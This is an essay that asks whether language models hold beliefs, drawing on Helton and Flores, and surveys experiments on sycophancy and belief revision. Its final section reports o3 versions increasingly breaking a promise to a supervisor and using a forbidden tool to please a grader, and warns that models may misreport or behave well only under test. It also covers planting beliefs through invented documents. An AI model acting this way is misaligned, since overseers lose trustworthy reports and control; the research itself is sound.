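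Shah and Velleman require that a belief actually be regulated for truth, at least weakly. Helton requires only the ability to respond to evidence, which a person may seldom use. She cites an experiment on people's views about drugs that improve mental or athletic performance. Participants tended to choose an argument for their own side to read, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged them to read an argument for the other side, they moderated their views, so they had been able to revise them all along.

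Her main argument has two premises:

1. If someone believes *p* and has strong, undefeated evidence that *p* is false, she has an obligation of rationality to revise the belief. (Other obligations, such as loyalty to one's child, may outweigh it.)
2. If someone has such an obligation, she can fulfill it with her present mechanisms and skills.
3. So anyone who believes *p* and has such evidence can revise the belief.

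The second premise is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Someone who reads no Mandarin has no obligation to correct her beliefs in response to a Mandarin text, even though she could take lessons. This might be because she lacks the evidence, so Helton adds the case of a person in the middle of a long proof who has all the evidence she needs but has reached the limit of what she can process. She has no obligation to draw the conclusion either.

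Sharon Ryan's counterexample is a person so fond of a friend that she cannot stop believing he is innocent, although the evidence shows that he stole from her. Helton agrees that she ought to stop, but replies that affection is a mental state, not a mechanism or skill. If she would change her mind once the affection faded, she has the relevant ability. If she would not change it even then, after years of considering the evidence, Helton thinks her view is not a belief and she has no obligation to revise it.

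In one example, Sheryl learns from good evidence that the farmer's market is on Fridays. A small brain injury then leaves her unable to revise this one view. She sees flyers for the new Sunday market and even visits it by accident, but still turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. Helton's account has the awkward consequence that Sheryl does not believe the market is on Fridays. Helton replies that people can also assert, act on and reason from a fantasy that pervades their lives. They can, but Sheryl isn't escaping from anything, and her view of the market seems much more like a belief than a fantasy does.

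Neil Van Leeuwen objected to inferring what someone can do from what they ought to do. A dog's owners may think she ought to come when they call, but that doesn't show that she can. Helton conceded that philosophers should give up her view if it turned out that people can't revise most of their attitudes, and she relies on experiments to show that they can. Likewise, we have to find out whether a language model can revise a state before we can say, on her view, that it ought to.

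Helton's condition does not cover how beliefs are formed. Some psychologists think that people automatically believe whatever they consider and reject it only afterwards, with effort. If they are right, a rule that beliefs must be formed on good evidence would leave people with few beliefs or none, so Helton rejects that rule. By the same reasoning, a language model could have beliefs even though it acquired them from text of very mixed quality.

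### Flores on what the concept of belief is for

In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores reaches a similar conclusion by asking why people have a concept of belief. She borrows the method from Edward Craig, who suggested that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. Flores proposes that the concept of belief picks out attitudes that people can change by offering evidence, which helps them know when reasoning with someone is worth trying. Bullying and emotional appeals may also change someone's mind, but they do not offer evidence for the claim under discussion.

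For Flores, a believer must have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence, which she can have even when circumstances prevent her from using it. Requiring that anyone be able to change the attitude with evidence at any time would exclude many ordinary beliefs. But if a single freak accident were enough to meet the requirement, calling an attitude a belief would tell us very little about it.

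She rejects Helton's first premise because animals have beliefs but no obligations. She claims only that we can assess a belief by how well it responds to evidence. Her version is easier to apply to a language model because we don't have to decide whether the model has obligations.

People also use the concept of belief to predict behavior, and Sheryl's view of the market is as useful for this as any belief. Flores answers that desires help to predict behavior too, so being useful for prediction is not enough to make a state a belief. But one could define belief by its particular role in guiding action, as Stalnaker does. Flores is open to the weaker view that responding to evidence is typical of belief but not necessary for it, and her argument seems to support that view at least as well as the stronger one.

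### Capacities and masks

Someone has a capacity if she would succeed under suitable conditions, which may be rare. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, gives the example of a runner who can finish ten kilometers in under 40 minutes but will not do so with an injured knee. Philosophers say that a factor "masks" a capacity when it prevents the capacity from showing without removing it, as thick padding stops a fragile glass from breaking. Exhaustion, strong wishes and biases in reasoning can all mask a person's capacity to respond to evidence.

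Any failure to respond to evidence could be blamed on a hidden mask, so appealing to masks risks excusing every failure. Flores offers a test that limits this. An attitude is not a belief if it fails to change as it rationally should when evidence arrives in good conditions and nothing is masking the capacity to respond. Suppose a teacher grading papers at home imagines that she is on a tropical vacation. She sees that she is at home and believes it, so her capacity to respond to evidence is working. The daydream continues anyway, so it isn't a belief. Applying the test fairly requires identifying the supposed mask and checking whether the attitude responds when that mask is weaker.

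### Animals, delusions and threatened beliefs

The capacity to respond to evidence does not require language or reflection. Bees seem to keep a mental map of their surroundings and to update it when another bee's dance indicates where pollen is. Caterpillars climb trees by moving towards the light. When experimenters put a lamp at the bottom, the caterpillars climb down and starve. Flores concludes that bees probably meet the condition and that the caterpillars' climbing does not come from a state that meets it.

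Delusions are a harder case. People with Cotard delusion say they are dead, and keep saying so when others point out that they are talking. Some philosophers conclude that delusions are not beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti and others think delusions plainly are beliefs, and conclude that a belief need not respond to evidence. Flores rejects the assumption both sides share, that delusions cannot respond to evidence.

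J.K., a patient who believed she was dead, said that feeling her own heartbeat did not show she was alive, but agreed that other people would feel no heartbeat if they were dead. She understood what the evidence would normally mean and made an exception for herself. Other patients avoid evidence against their delusions, and they would have no reason to do so if it could not affect them. When another patient with J.K.'s delusion, LU, was asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, she said that her grandmother had been still, with her eyes closed. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, became less certain, and within a week no longer seemed to have the delusion.

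Therapy that helps patients test their delusions against evidence also has some effect, though it is mostly small to medium and many patients do not respond. Flores argues that a few sessions are unlikely to create a new capacity to respond to evidence, so the patients who improve probably had it already. Strange experiences, which may continue every day, can mask this capacity. In Capgras delusion, for example, a man recognizes his wife's face but no longer feels the usual warmth, and he concludes that an impostor has replaced her. Flores's argument is convincing for patients who recover, but extending it to those who never do requires assuming that they are like the patients who recover.

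Ordinary beliefs can resist evidence too. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, argue that people update different beliefs through different processes. Someone who thinks that the Amazon is the longest river will readily drop that belief when shown that the Nile is longer. But when evidence threatens a belief central to how she sees herself, a "psychological immune system" protects it, and her confidence in it may even rise. Mandelbaum, in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, takes such findings to show that people do not update their beliefs as Bayesian theories predict.

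Porot and Mandelbaum take belief to be whatever state plays roughly the role that everyday psychology gives it, and they leave it to experiments to discover how that state behaves. On this approach, many beliefs may respond to evidence without that being part of what makes them beliefs. Helton lists Mandelbaum among the philosophers who accept that some beliefs are unrevisable.

Flores would say that the immune system masks a capacity to respond to evidence. On her model, this capacity governs every belief, but motives, emotions and outside factors such as a person's social group interfere with it. Both sides can explain why a loyal party member ignores a scandal, but they disagree about what would happen if she stopped caring about the party. Flores's view implies that the party member would then respond to the evidence. If some attitudes stayed fixed after the motive had gone, Flores's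 opponents could call them unrevisable beliefs, but she would have to deny that they are beliefs. The existing evidence that people can revise most of their views favors neither side, because both expect it.

### Whether a language model can update

Critics sometimes say that language models lack beliefs because the models cannot update on evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply in *Going Whole Hog* that many people are dogmatic and still have beliefs. Their reply shows that a believer can fail to update, but not that something *unable* to update could have beliefs.

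Cappelen and Dever's other reply is an example. A user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that he has drawn one at random. ChatGPT is 99.9 percent confident that the marble is red. When he adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT's confidence drops to zero. Cappelen and Dever count being told something as a way of encountering facts, so they reject the skeptical objection that ChatGPT has only received more text. People depend on their senses much as ChatGPT depends on what people write. ChatGPT cannot look in the bag, but this does not matter, because someone who doubts one report can check it against others.

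They are right that testimony is evidence. But a student could give the same answers in an exam without believing that anybody has a bag of marbles. As Helton points out, people can draw the same conclusions from suppositions as from beliefs. The example shows that ChatGPT can reason with new information, which it would need to do to revise a belief.

A better example would start from something the model already treats as true of the actual world, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Suppose a user shows it an official notice that the capital has moved to Kraków. If the model then directs a visitor to the parliament in Kraków, and switches back to Warsaw after being shown that the notice was forged, its answers are following the evidence in a way that matters outside the exercise.

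### Conversation, training and direct edits

In a conversation like this, the model's weights stay the same. The notice becomes part of the text the model processes, which changes what it writes next. The change usually ends with the conversation unless the system stores a record of it. People forget things too, so a temporary change can still count as a revision.

Training makes lasting changes to a model's weights, but these changes may not be responses to evidence. Cappelen and Dever themselves doubt that training text *tells* a model anything, because a model that has not yet learned English cannot understand what it reads. This reason doesn't apply to further training of a model that already handles English well. Even then, a hundred copies of one unreliable article are hardly better evidence than one copy, but they affect the loss a hundred times unless developers remove the duplicates.

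Flores distinguishes responding to evidence, where a single piece can be enough, from learning by association, which takes repeated experience. Pretraining looks more like association. But when Helton made a similar distinction, a commenter pointed out that a sufficiently sophisticated associative system can carry out rational thought. Repetition also influences people, and Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study in which it made them rate even "The Earth is a perfect square" as truer. Whether training amounts to responding to evidence depends on whether it can take account of a source's reliability as well as how often its words appear, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

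Researchers can also edit a model's weights to change its answer to a particular question. Such an edit is much more like an accident than a change of mind. Helton describes someone who loses her belief that today is Wednesday because lightning strikes her. She has not responded to evidence. A researcher may have excellent evidence for making an edit, but the researcher responds to that evidence, not the model. The edited state could still be a belief if the model can revise it when someone later presents evidence against it.

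An edit may also leave related answers unchanged. The model could still have beliefs in that case, since people's beliefs may be fragmented too. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe theories on which a person can store several copies of the same belief separately, and can update one belief without updating others logically related to it.

### The weights, the running instance or the persona

Whether a model can revise its beliefs also depends on what we count as the believer. If the believer is the weights, nothing a user says changes its beliefs. The stored information that Warsaw is Poland's capital would be like Sheryl's view of the market, at least until the next round of training. Training could change it, but Helton does not count abilities that someone would gain only by acquiring new mechanisms or skills. Training can create such abilities, so successful retraining is weaker evidence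 than successful therapy that the capacity already existed.

If the believer is a running instance, meaning one copy of the model handling one conversation, it can revise its belief about which city is Poland's capital while thousands of other instances keep theirs. This fits Helton's distinction between mechanisms and mental states fairly well, because the weights provide the mechanisms and the instance has the states that change in response to evidence.

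A third candidate is the persona, the character that the model presents. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a medieval astronomer who insists that the Sun circles the Earth. The astronomer dismisses every observation the user offers. When the user ends the game, the chatbot says that the Earth circles the Sun. The astronomer's stubbornness was part of a performance, like the movements of the child pretending to be an elephant, so it is little evidence of what the instance can revise.

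If the helpful assistant's answers about the world respond to evidence, and the running instance relies on them in every role that doesn't call for pretending, it is hard to see what would make them a pretense. This is so even though one might call the assistant that users normally meet another character, since developers train it too. The running instance seems the best candidate for the believer when the question is whether evidence can change a belief, because the evidence and the changed answer both occur there.

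### The evidence has to be the reason

A belief can change in the direction that the evidence supports without changing *because of* the evidence. Helton imagines someone who believes that there are no extraterrestrials. She reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one, falls off her chair in shock and hits her head, and the blow happens to destroy the belief. Reading the evidence led to the change, but only by causing her fall. Philosophers call the missing relation "basing". A belief is based on evidence if the evidence is why the person holds it, in the way that reasons normally are.

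It is easy to get this wrong with a chatbot. Suppose a model correctly says that a museum closes on Mondays, and a user sends one of these replies:

- "I was there last Monday and it was open."
- "That's ridiculous. I've planned my whole trip around going on Monday."
- "That's ridiculous. I was there last Monday and it was open."

The first reply offers evidence, the second expresses only displeasure, and the third does both. Suppose the model answers the third by saying that the museum must be open on Mondays because the user has been there on one. That reason is sensible, but if the model would also have given in to the user who had only planned a trip, displeasure may have been enough, and the reason may have played no part. If evidence alone and displeasure alone would each have changed the answer, we can't tell from the model's explanation which one did.

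Cappelen and Dever take a model's stated reasons more or less at face value. When they ask ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it mentions the band's abrasive sound and the musicians it inspired, and they treat this as a substantial justification. It may well be one, but a model trained on human writing could also produce what looks like a good justification for an answer it gave for some other reason. People do this too. According to Flores, a patient who insisted that his own hand belonged to his doctor was asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands. He replied that the doctor had three arms and so must have three hands.

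### Masked evidence or approval

Suppose the model gives in to the user who has only planned a trip, although it had good grounds for saying that the museum closes on Mondays and she gave it no evidence to the contrary. If its state really changes, there are two possible explanations. The model may have a capacity to follow evidence, which her displeasure masks, as affection masks that capacity in the woman who believes in her friend's innocence. Or approval may regulate the state, so that the model takes to be true whatever will please the user, and evidence matters only when it affects what will please her.

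The model may also be misreporting a state that never changed, as when it praises a poem it represents as mediocre. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as a toy model, that a chatbot believes something because it is disposed to say it, which would leave little room for such misreporting. But a chatbot may be disposed to say "open" to a disappointed traveler and "closed" to everyone else. Cappelen and Dever would then need to explain which of these it believes.

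Displeasure is sometimes evidence. If the user is the museum's director, her annoyance suggests that the model has made a mistake. A fair test therefore has to use displeasure that has no bearing on the answer. Nor is it enough to tell the model that the user wants the truth, because a model regulated by approval would then have a reason to follow the evidence too. Researchers would need to vary the evidence and the user's wishes separately. The two explanations predict different patterns:

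| Situation | If displeasure masks a capacity to follow evidence | If approval regulates the state |
|---|---|---|
| The user has no apparent preference, and new evidence counts against the model's answer | The answer changes to fit the evidence | The answer changes only if the new one seems more likely to please |
| The user is equally displeased each time, but the evidence ranges from weak to overwhelming | The model gives in less often when the evidence is stronger | The strength of the evidence makes no difference unless it affects what will please her |
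| The user stops pressing, and a later task depends on the fact | The model tends to return to the answer that the evidence supports | The model uses whichever answer will please her now |
| The user wants a false answer, and asks what a stranger with the same evidence should conclude | The model can say what the evidence supports, as J.K. could about other people | The model tends to give the answer the user wants |

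No single row is decisive. If a mask completely hid the capacity, the first column would look like the second in the rows where the user is displeased. If the model returns to its original answer in a later task, its state may never have changed. The most informative comparison is between weak and strong evidence when the user's reaction would be the same, because approval could not then explain a difference in the model's answers.

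A model might also follow evidence about some subjects, such as rivers, but give in about others, such as the quality of a user's poems. Porot and Mandelbaum similarly think that people protect only the beliefs they care about. Helton's and Flores's conditions apply to each state separately, so the model could have beliefs about rivers even if its opinions of poems were not beliefs.

Even if approval regulates a state, the state might still follow evidence most of the time, since true answers often please users. Flores considers a person who decides to make her daydreams match her evidence. The daydreams would then respond to evidence, but only as long as she wanted them to. Flores says this is not the capacity belief requires, because evidence regulates belief directly. A model that followed evidence only when that would please someone would fail her condition for the same reason.

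This is a claim about how the state works now. Training by approval could have produced a state that evidence regulates directly, just as a child who learned geography for praise can later correct her beliefs from a map when nobody is there to praise her.

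## Do language models follow evidence or approval?

A chatbot that changes its answer because a user disagrees may be doing what it should, since other people's opinions are often evidence. Whether it has changed too much depends on how good the evidence was. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in *p*, and a user who is right 60 percent of the time on such questions says that *p* is false. The probability that she would say this is 0.4 if *p* is true and 0.6 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the model's new credence:

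(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

A small drop in the model's confidence is therefore reasonable. The user's testimony doesn't support a drop to 0.4, which would be justified only if she were right about 93 percent of the time. Staying at 0.9 is a mistake too, but a slight one. If the user then repeats herself more angrily, she adds little or no evidence, so the model's confidence should stay near 0.86.

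The calculation is simpler in odds. The model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of *p*, and the user's testimony multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, giving 6 to 1. Researchers often report changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because the same evidence then adds or subtracts the same amount wherever the model starts. Here the testimony subtracts about 0.4.

Many tests of chatbots record only whether the answer changes, which can mislead. A model that starts with 0.55 confidence in *p* should drop to about 0.45 after hearing the same user, and so should switch its answer from *p* to not-*p*. A switch is clearly excessive only if the model had good reason to be confident or the user offered nothing of value.

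### Updating when nobody needs pleasing

The simplest experiments leave the user's wishes out. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions together with passages of different quality, and asked for an answer and the model's confidence in it. A conflicting passage had false statements in place of the true ones, and an irrelevant passage belonged to some other question. These are GPT-4o's averages on science questions:

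| Passage | Confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Good | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Good, with contradicting sentences added | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Conflicting | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Irrelevant | 86.1 | 70.0 |

GPT-4o's confidence mostly moved in the right direction. Irrelevant passages lowered its confidence by about 6 points and GPT-3.5's by about 14, though they should have made no difference. In a separate test, both models were more confident when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, but their accuracy did not always improve.

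GPT-3.5 had more trouble with conflicting evidence. On school mathematics problems, misleading explanations raised its confidence from 74 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent. The rise in confidence may be rational, because the percentages measure confidence in whatever answer the model gives. Someone who trusts a faulty solution and adopts its answer may reasonably be surer of that answer than of her own earlier guess. The model's response to irrelevant passages is a clearer failure.

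These results measure how well the models meet the evidential norm but do little to show that the norm applies, because a student can work out what a passage supports without believing the passage.

Belief-revision benchmarks test a harder skill, deciding whether an earlier conclusion still stands. Someone who concludes that a shop is open because it is Tuesday should think again on hearing that it is a public holiday, but not on hearing that it is raining. ReviseQA tests revision over several turns of logical reasoning. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reports that even large models scored near chance on Belief-R, a benchmark from 2024. Those models, which are now old, met the norm poorly. They sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when they should have.

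Much simpler networks gave a more encouraging result. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small networks to predict words in an artificial language that could only express which of 200 items came before which. The networks' credences were inconsistent even though the training texts were consistent. Further training on texts that the networks generated to express their provisional beliefs made the credences more coherent. When a network received a new fact during this self-training, it also adjusted its credences about related items, in rough agreement with Bayes' rule.

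This result bears on whether the evidential norm can apply, because the networks learned only to predict words and some of their states still came to respond to evidence across a whole set of related claims. This happened in a tiny language with no particular subject matter, and only with the help of the extra training, so the experiment shows that such states are possible but not that chatbots have them.

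### Whether an edited fact spreads to its consequences

If a model really takes a new fact to be true, it should also draw conclusions from it. Hofweber and colleagues trained a model on partly artificial text, and it was bad at drawing such conclusions when they updated its beliefs.

A newer method works better. Researchers write thousands of documents that treat a claim as true, such as news articles and internal memos, and train the model on them. Højmark and colleagues used this method and cite earlier work in which models applied the claims to indirectly related tasks and maintained them under hostile questioning.

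In their preliminary experiments, the new beliefs spread further than intended. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then used invented documents to teach it that European law favors a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the style, although nothing in the documents described the leadership's view. In some other tasks, though, the models seldom recalled what they had learned.

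Such inferences are evidence that the planted states work like beliefs and that the norms could therefore apply to them. But they provide little evidence about whether a model meets the evidential norm, because the researchers planted claims that were false and often implausible.

### Telling an opinion's evidence from its pressure

Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user when the evidence does not support it. To measure it, researchers have to separate the information in a user's opinion from the social pressure that comes with it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses two kinds of follow-up message. A pressure message expresses disagreement without adding information, as in "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" An evidence message adds relevant information, such as a reference note. A good model would keep its answer after the pressure message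 and reconsider it after the evidence message.

The division is practical but slightly too neat, because disagreement from someone who is usually right is also evidence. The definitions in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) have the same problem. They count a model as sycophantic if an authority's assertion changes its answers at all, or if changing the supporting text doesn't change them. Under the first rule, a model would count as sycophantic if its confidence dropped from 0.9 to 0.86 after an authority disagreed, though that drop may be exactly right. A model could satisfy the second rule even if it changed its answer in the wrong direction when the text changed.

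*Resist and Update* (2026) solves this by stating how reliable the user is. Each test has a hidden fact with two equally likely values and some clues of known strength, so the right credence can be calculated exactly. The user then voices the same disagreement in several versions of the test. In some she is a reliable witness, and in others she is no better than a coin toss and the model should ignore her. A model that treats these versions alike must be responding to something other than evidence. The setup is artificial, since real users seldom come with a known error rate.

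Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured sycophancy without stating how reliable a source was. They asked models to estimate probabilities in three situations: when nobody had given an opinion, when a named third person had predicted the outcome, and when the user had. A third person's prediction carries information but puts less pressure on the model to agree, so they took any further shift when the prediction came from the user as a measure of sycophancy. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behavior was acceptable in a given culture.

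When the user predicted an outcome, GPT-4o mini's log-odds for that outcome rose by 0.398. A third person's prediction raised them by 0.323, so only 0.075 came from the prediction being the user's. The extra shift for the user was similar in Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.069. A shift of that size raises a probability of 50 percent to about 52 percent. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B hardly reacted to a third person's prediction but shifted by a further 1.163 when the prediction was the user's, which is enough to raise 50 percent to 76 percent.

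The comparison assumes that the user and the third person are equally good witnesses. They may not be when a user asks about a negotiation she took part in, so a shift of 0.07 could be legitimate. A shift of 1.163 is much harder to justify.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the models' final probabilities were consistent with their other estimates. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be with and without the outcome. From these answers they calculated what the model's final probability ought to be. The user's opinion usually made the error worse when a model had already changed its estimate too much, and usually reduced the error when the model had changed it too little. A model can therefore look more rational because it is sycophantic, but the improvement is accidental.

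Training can reduce the bias. After Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on estimates that fitted Bayes' rule, the extra shift for the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, while the shift for a third person rose from about zero to 0.657. The model then treated the two opinions more alike. All these figures concern whether stated probabilities meet a norm of rational updating. Atwell and colleagues do not assume that the numbers reflect anything inside the model.

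### Whether the user's approval explains it

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that training on human preferences teaches models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this overstates the user's role. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. To each question they added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and they varied who made the claim.

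The models often adopted the wrong answer, but experts, reference works and the output of a lookup tool influenced them much more than the user did. When the researchers stated how often a source had been right, the models were more likely to follow a source with a better record. When the user backed one wrong answer and a credible source backed another, models that changed their answer more often switched to the source's. The user still had some influence, since an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from her than from a neutral third party. Atwell and colleagues found the same.

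Shapira and colleagues then told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This counts against the idea that the model privately keeps to the right answer while telling the user what she wants to hear. But training on approval could still have created a habit of deferring that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

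This evidence suggests that sycophantic models do respond to evidence but fail to meet the evidential norm. A system that followed only the user's wishes would have no reason to prefer an expert to the user. Their responsiveness to evidence supports applying the norm to these models, at least on Flores's account, where the norm depends on the capacity to respond rationally.

In other experiments, the models seemed less discerning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Simply stating the wrong answer produced sycophantic answers 57.91 percent of the time, compared with 45.11 percent for appeals to authority and 39.78 percent for appeals to what other people think. If the models had been weighing evidence, appeals to authority should have swayed them more often than the bare statement did.

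Wording alone can affect whether a model accepts a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 18 open models with false statements phrased in 19 ways. Citing an authority made a statement more persuasive and expressing doubt made it less so, as one would expect if the models treated the wording as evidence. But orders such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" also worked well, and so did speaking as if to a small child, which adds no evidence.

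Larger models yielded less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions yielded less than models that were only pretrained. The second difference counts against the view that later training is the main reason models defer. Pretraining alone already teaches a model to continue a text consistently with what came before.

### How far the response departs from Bayes' rule

A model can give better sources more weight without giving them the right weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested for this in three small models. They gave the models four-option questions with an added remark that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular answer was right. They ran each question hundreds of times to estimate how the remark changed the probability of that answer.

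The professor's opinion had the most influence, but the dog's had almost exactly as much as the friend's. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the answer by an average of at least 2, enough to raise its probability from 25 to 71 percent. Qwen's reasoning included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

Guo and colleagues then told Qwen and Gemma how often a predictor was right. Suppose it is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It will name a given option with probability *r* if that option is right, and with probability (1 − *r*)/3 if it is wrong. Hearing the option named should therefore multiply its odds by the ratio of the two, so that

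change in log-odds = log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

A predictor with an accuracy of 25 percent is only guessing, so its choice should not change the log-odds of the option it names. Below 25 percent, its choice should count against that option. As the stated accuracy goes from 5 to 95 percent, the change in log-odds should rise by 5.89, but it rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the named option even when the researchers said that the predictor was never right. They also moved slightly towards it when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

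The models could lower an option's probability when the hint was explicit. If a professor said that an option was wrong, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models seldom inferred from a source's bad record that its choice was probably wrong. This is a serious failure by the evidential norm. Size may be part of the reason, since these models are tiny compared with those Shapira and colleagues tested.

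In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues showed how rewards could produce this pattern. They taught a small network to answer invented questions using hints from two sources, only one of them informative. They then rewarded it equally for agreeing with either source. Afterwards the network also moved towards the uninformative source, but still moved further towards the informative one.

The experiment suggests that both explanations of sycophancy can be true, because a model that gives better sources more weight may also have learned from rewards to give every source too much weight. Shapira and colleagues show that models respond to evidence, but their findings do not rule out approval as a cause of how strongly models respond to weak evidence.

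### Stubbornness as the opposite fault

A model could avoid all sycophancy by never changing its answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore compared how often models adopt a suggestion from a user with how often they adopt one from a credible source. In half of the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and the source's 98 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and the source's 27 percent of the time.

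Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also ignored most suggestions from sources that deserved attention. Some of this may be reasonable, since a model that is more confident in its first answer should change it less often. However, instructions not to be sycophantic made a single model less willing to follow good sources as well as the user, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

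Shapira and colleagues searched two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for the weights that supported sycophantic answers. They identified 1,000, out of billions, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of credible sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. By comparison, repeating the original search with fresh examples recovered 70 to 85 percent, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete.

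If sycophancy is a misuse of the capacity to revise answers on evidence, we would expect the two behaviors to share a mechanism. They would also share one if both came from a cruder tendency to copy whatever answer the text suggests. The larger models' graded response to a source's record favors the first explanation, while the dog's influence on the smallest models favors the second.

Models sometimes hold to the facts even when they should simply agree. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models gave it 28 percentage points less often when X was false. In much of their written reasoning, they checked whether X was true. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check, accuracy on false beliefs introduced with phrases such as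 "I think" rose from 48 to 81 percent. The models had misread the question, but a system that always agreed with the user would not have made this mistake.

### Pressure without evidence

Sokol and colleagues tested whether models would give up well-established propositions without being given specific evidence against them. The five propositions were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. After a model had rejected the opposite claim, they applied social pressure and raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

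All 16 models gave way at some point. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and social pressure was enough. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted social pressure and gave way only after longer skeptical arguments.

A model that gives way could be endorsing the false claim or suspending judgment about the true one, and the published results do not separate the two. Doubts about whether a model can check its training data apply equally to the claims that the Earth is round and that it is flat, so they give it no reason to say the Earth is flat. A model that did say so violated the evidential norm. Suspending judgment is easier to excuse, since philosophers have also found general skeptical arguments hard to answer. But a model that took the argument seriously would have to suspend judgment about nearly everything, not just the Earth's shape.

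The experiment also doesn't show how often models give way, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run. They write in one place that the conversation stops as soon as the model gives way, and in another that it always continues for 20 turns, so it is hard to tell whether models went back to the truth. They did not put people through the same conversations, so there is no human rate for comparison.

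Sokol and colleagues take no position on whether the models have beliefs at all. They conclude only that the five propositions did not function as "core beliefs", commitments that other beliefs depend on and that a person keeps even when she cannot answer an objection. Someone can have ordinary beliefs about these subjects without having core beliefs about them. Helton's condition even requires beliefs to be revisable, although she means revision in response to evidence.

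Sokol and colleagues also observed that the models tended to hold their position when they had a reply and to withdraw it when they did not. This supports the view that the norm applies to them, since it is a kind of sensitivity to argument, although a person who cannot refute a clever skeptic is usually right to go on believing that the Earth is round. The models may still have been playing along without saying so, and what they wrote does not establish whether their underlying state changed.

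### Siding with the grader

Approval can come from an automatic grader as well as from users. During reinforcement learning, the grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a grader mostly rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore used invented documents to make the two conflict. One copy of a model learned from them that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

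They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one training run, which did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to complete its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version | Taught that the grader rewards task completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
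|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. In conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over training. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to information about preferences in general.

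Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training other models to please a known party and testing whether the method could identify that party. It mostly did, but a model trained to please users still seemed to favor the grader in three of four sets of tasks. o3's tendency to follow the grader also grew unevenly, and the evidence for that growth was mixed on two sets of coding tasks. All of this evidence comes from one training run, and mainly from programming.

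The experiment shows that a model can act for approval, which is different from believing for approval. To break its promise for the grader's sake, the model needed a view about what the grader wanted, but no false belief about the promise, the tool or the task. When the researchers changed that view, the model's behavior changed accordingly. Beliefs normally guide action in this way, so the result slightly favors the idea that the norms of truth and evidence apply to such states. Apart from the falsehoods that the researchers introduced, the result is no evidence that these states fail either norm.

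A model's ability to distinguish its graders makes its statements less reliable. Such a model could keep track of the truth and still report something else when it predicts a reward for doing so. Its good behavior in a test might also depend on what it predicts the test will reward.

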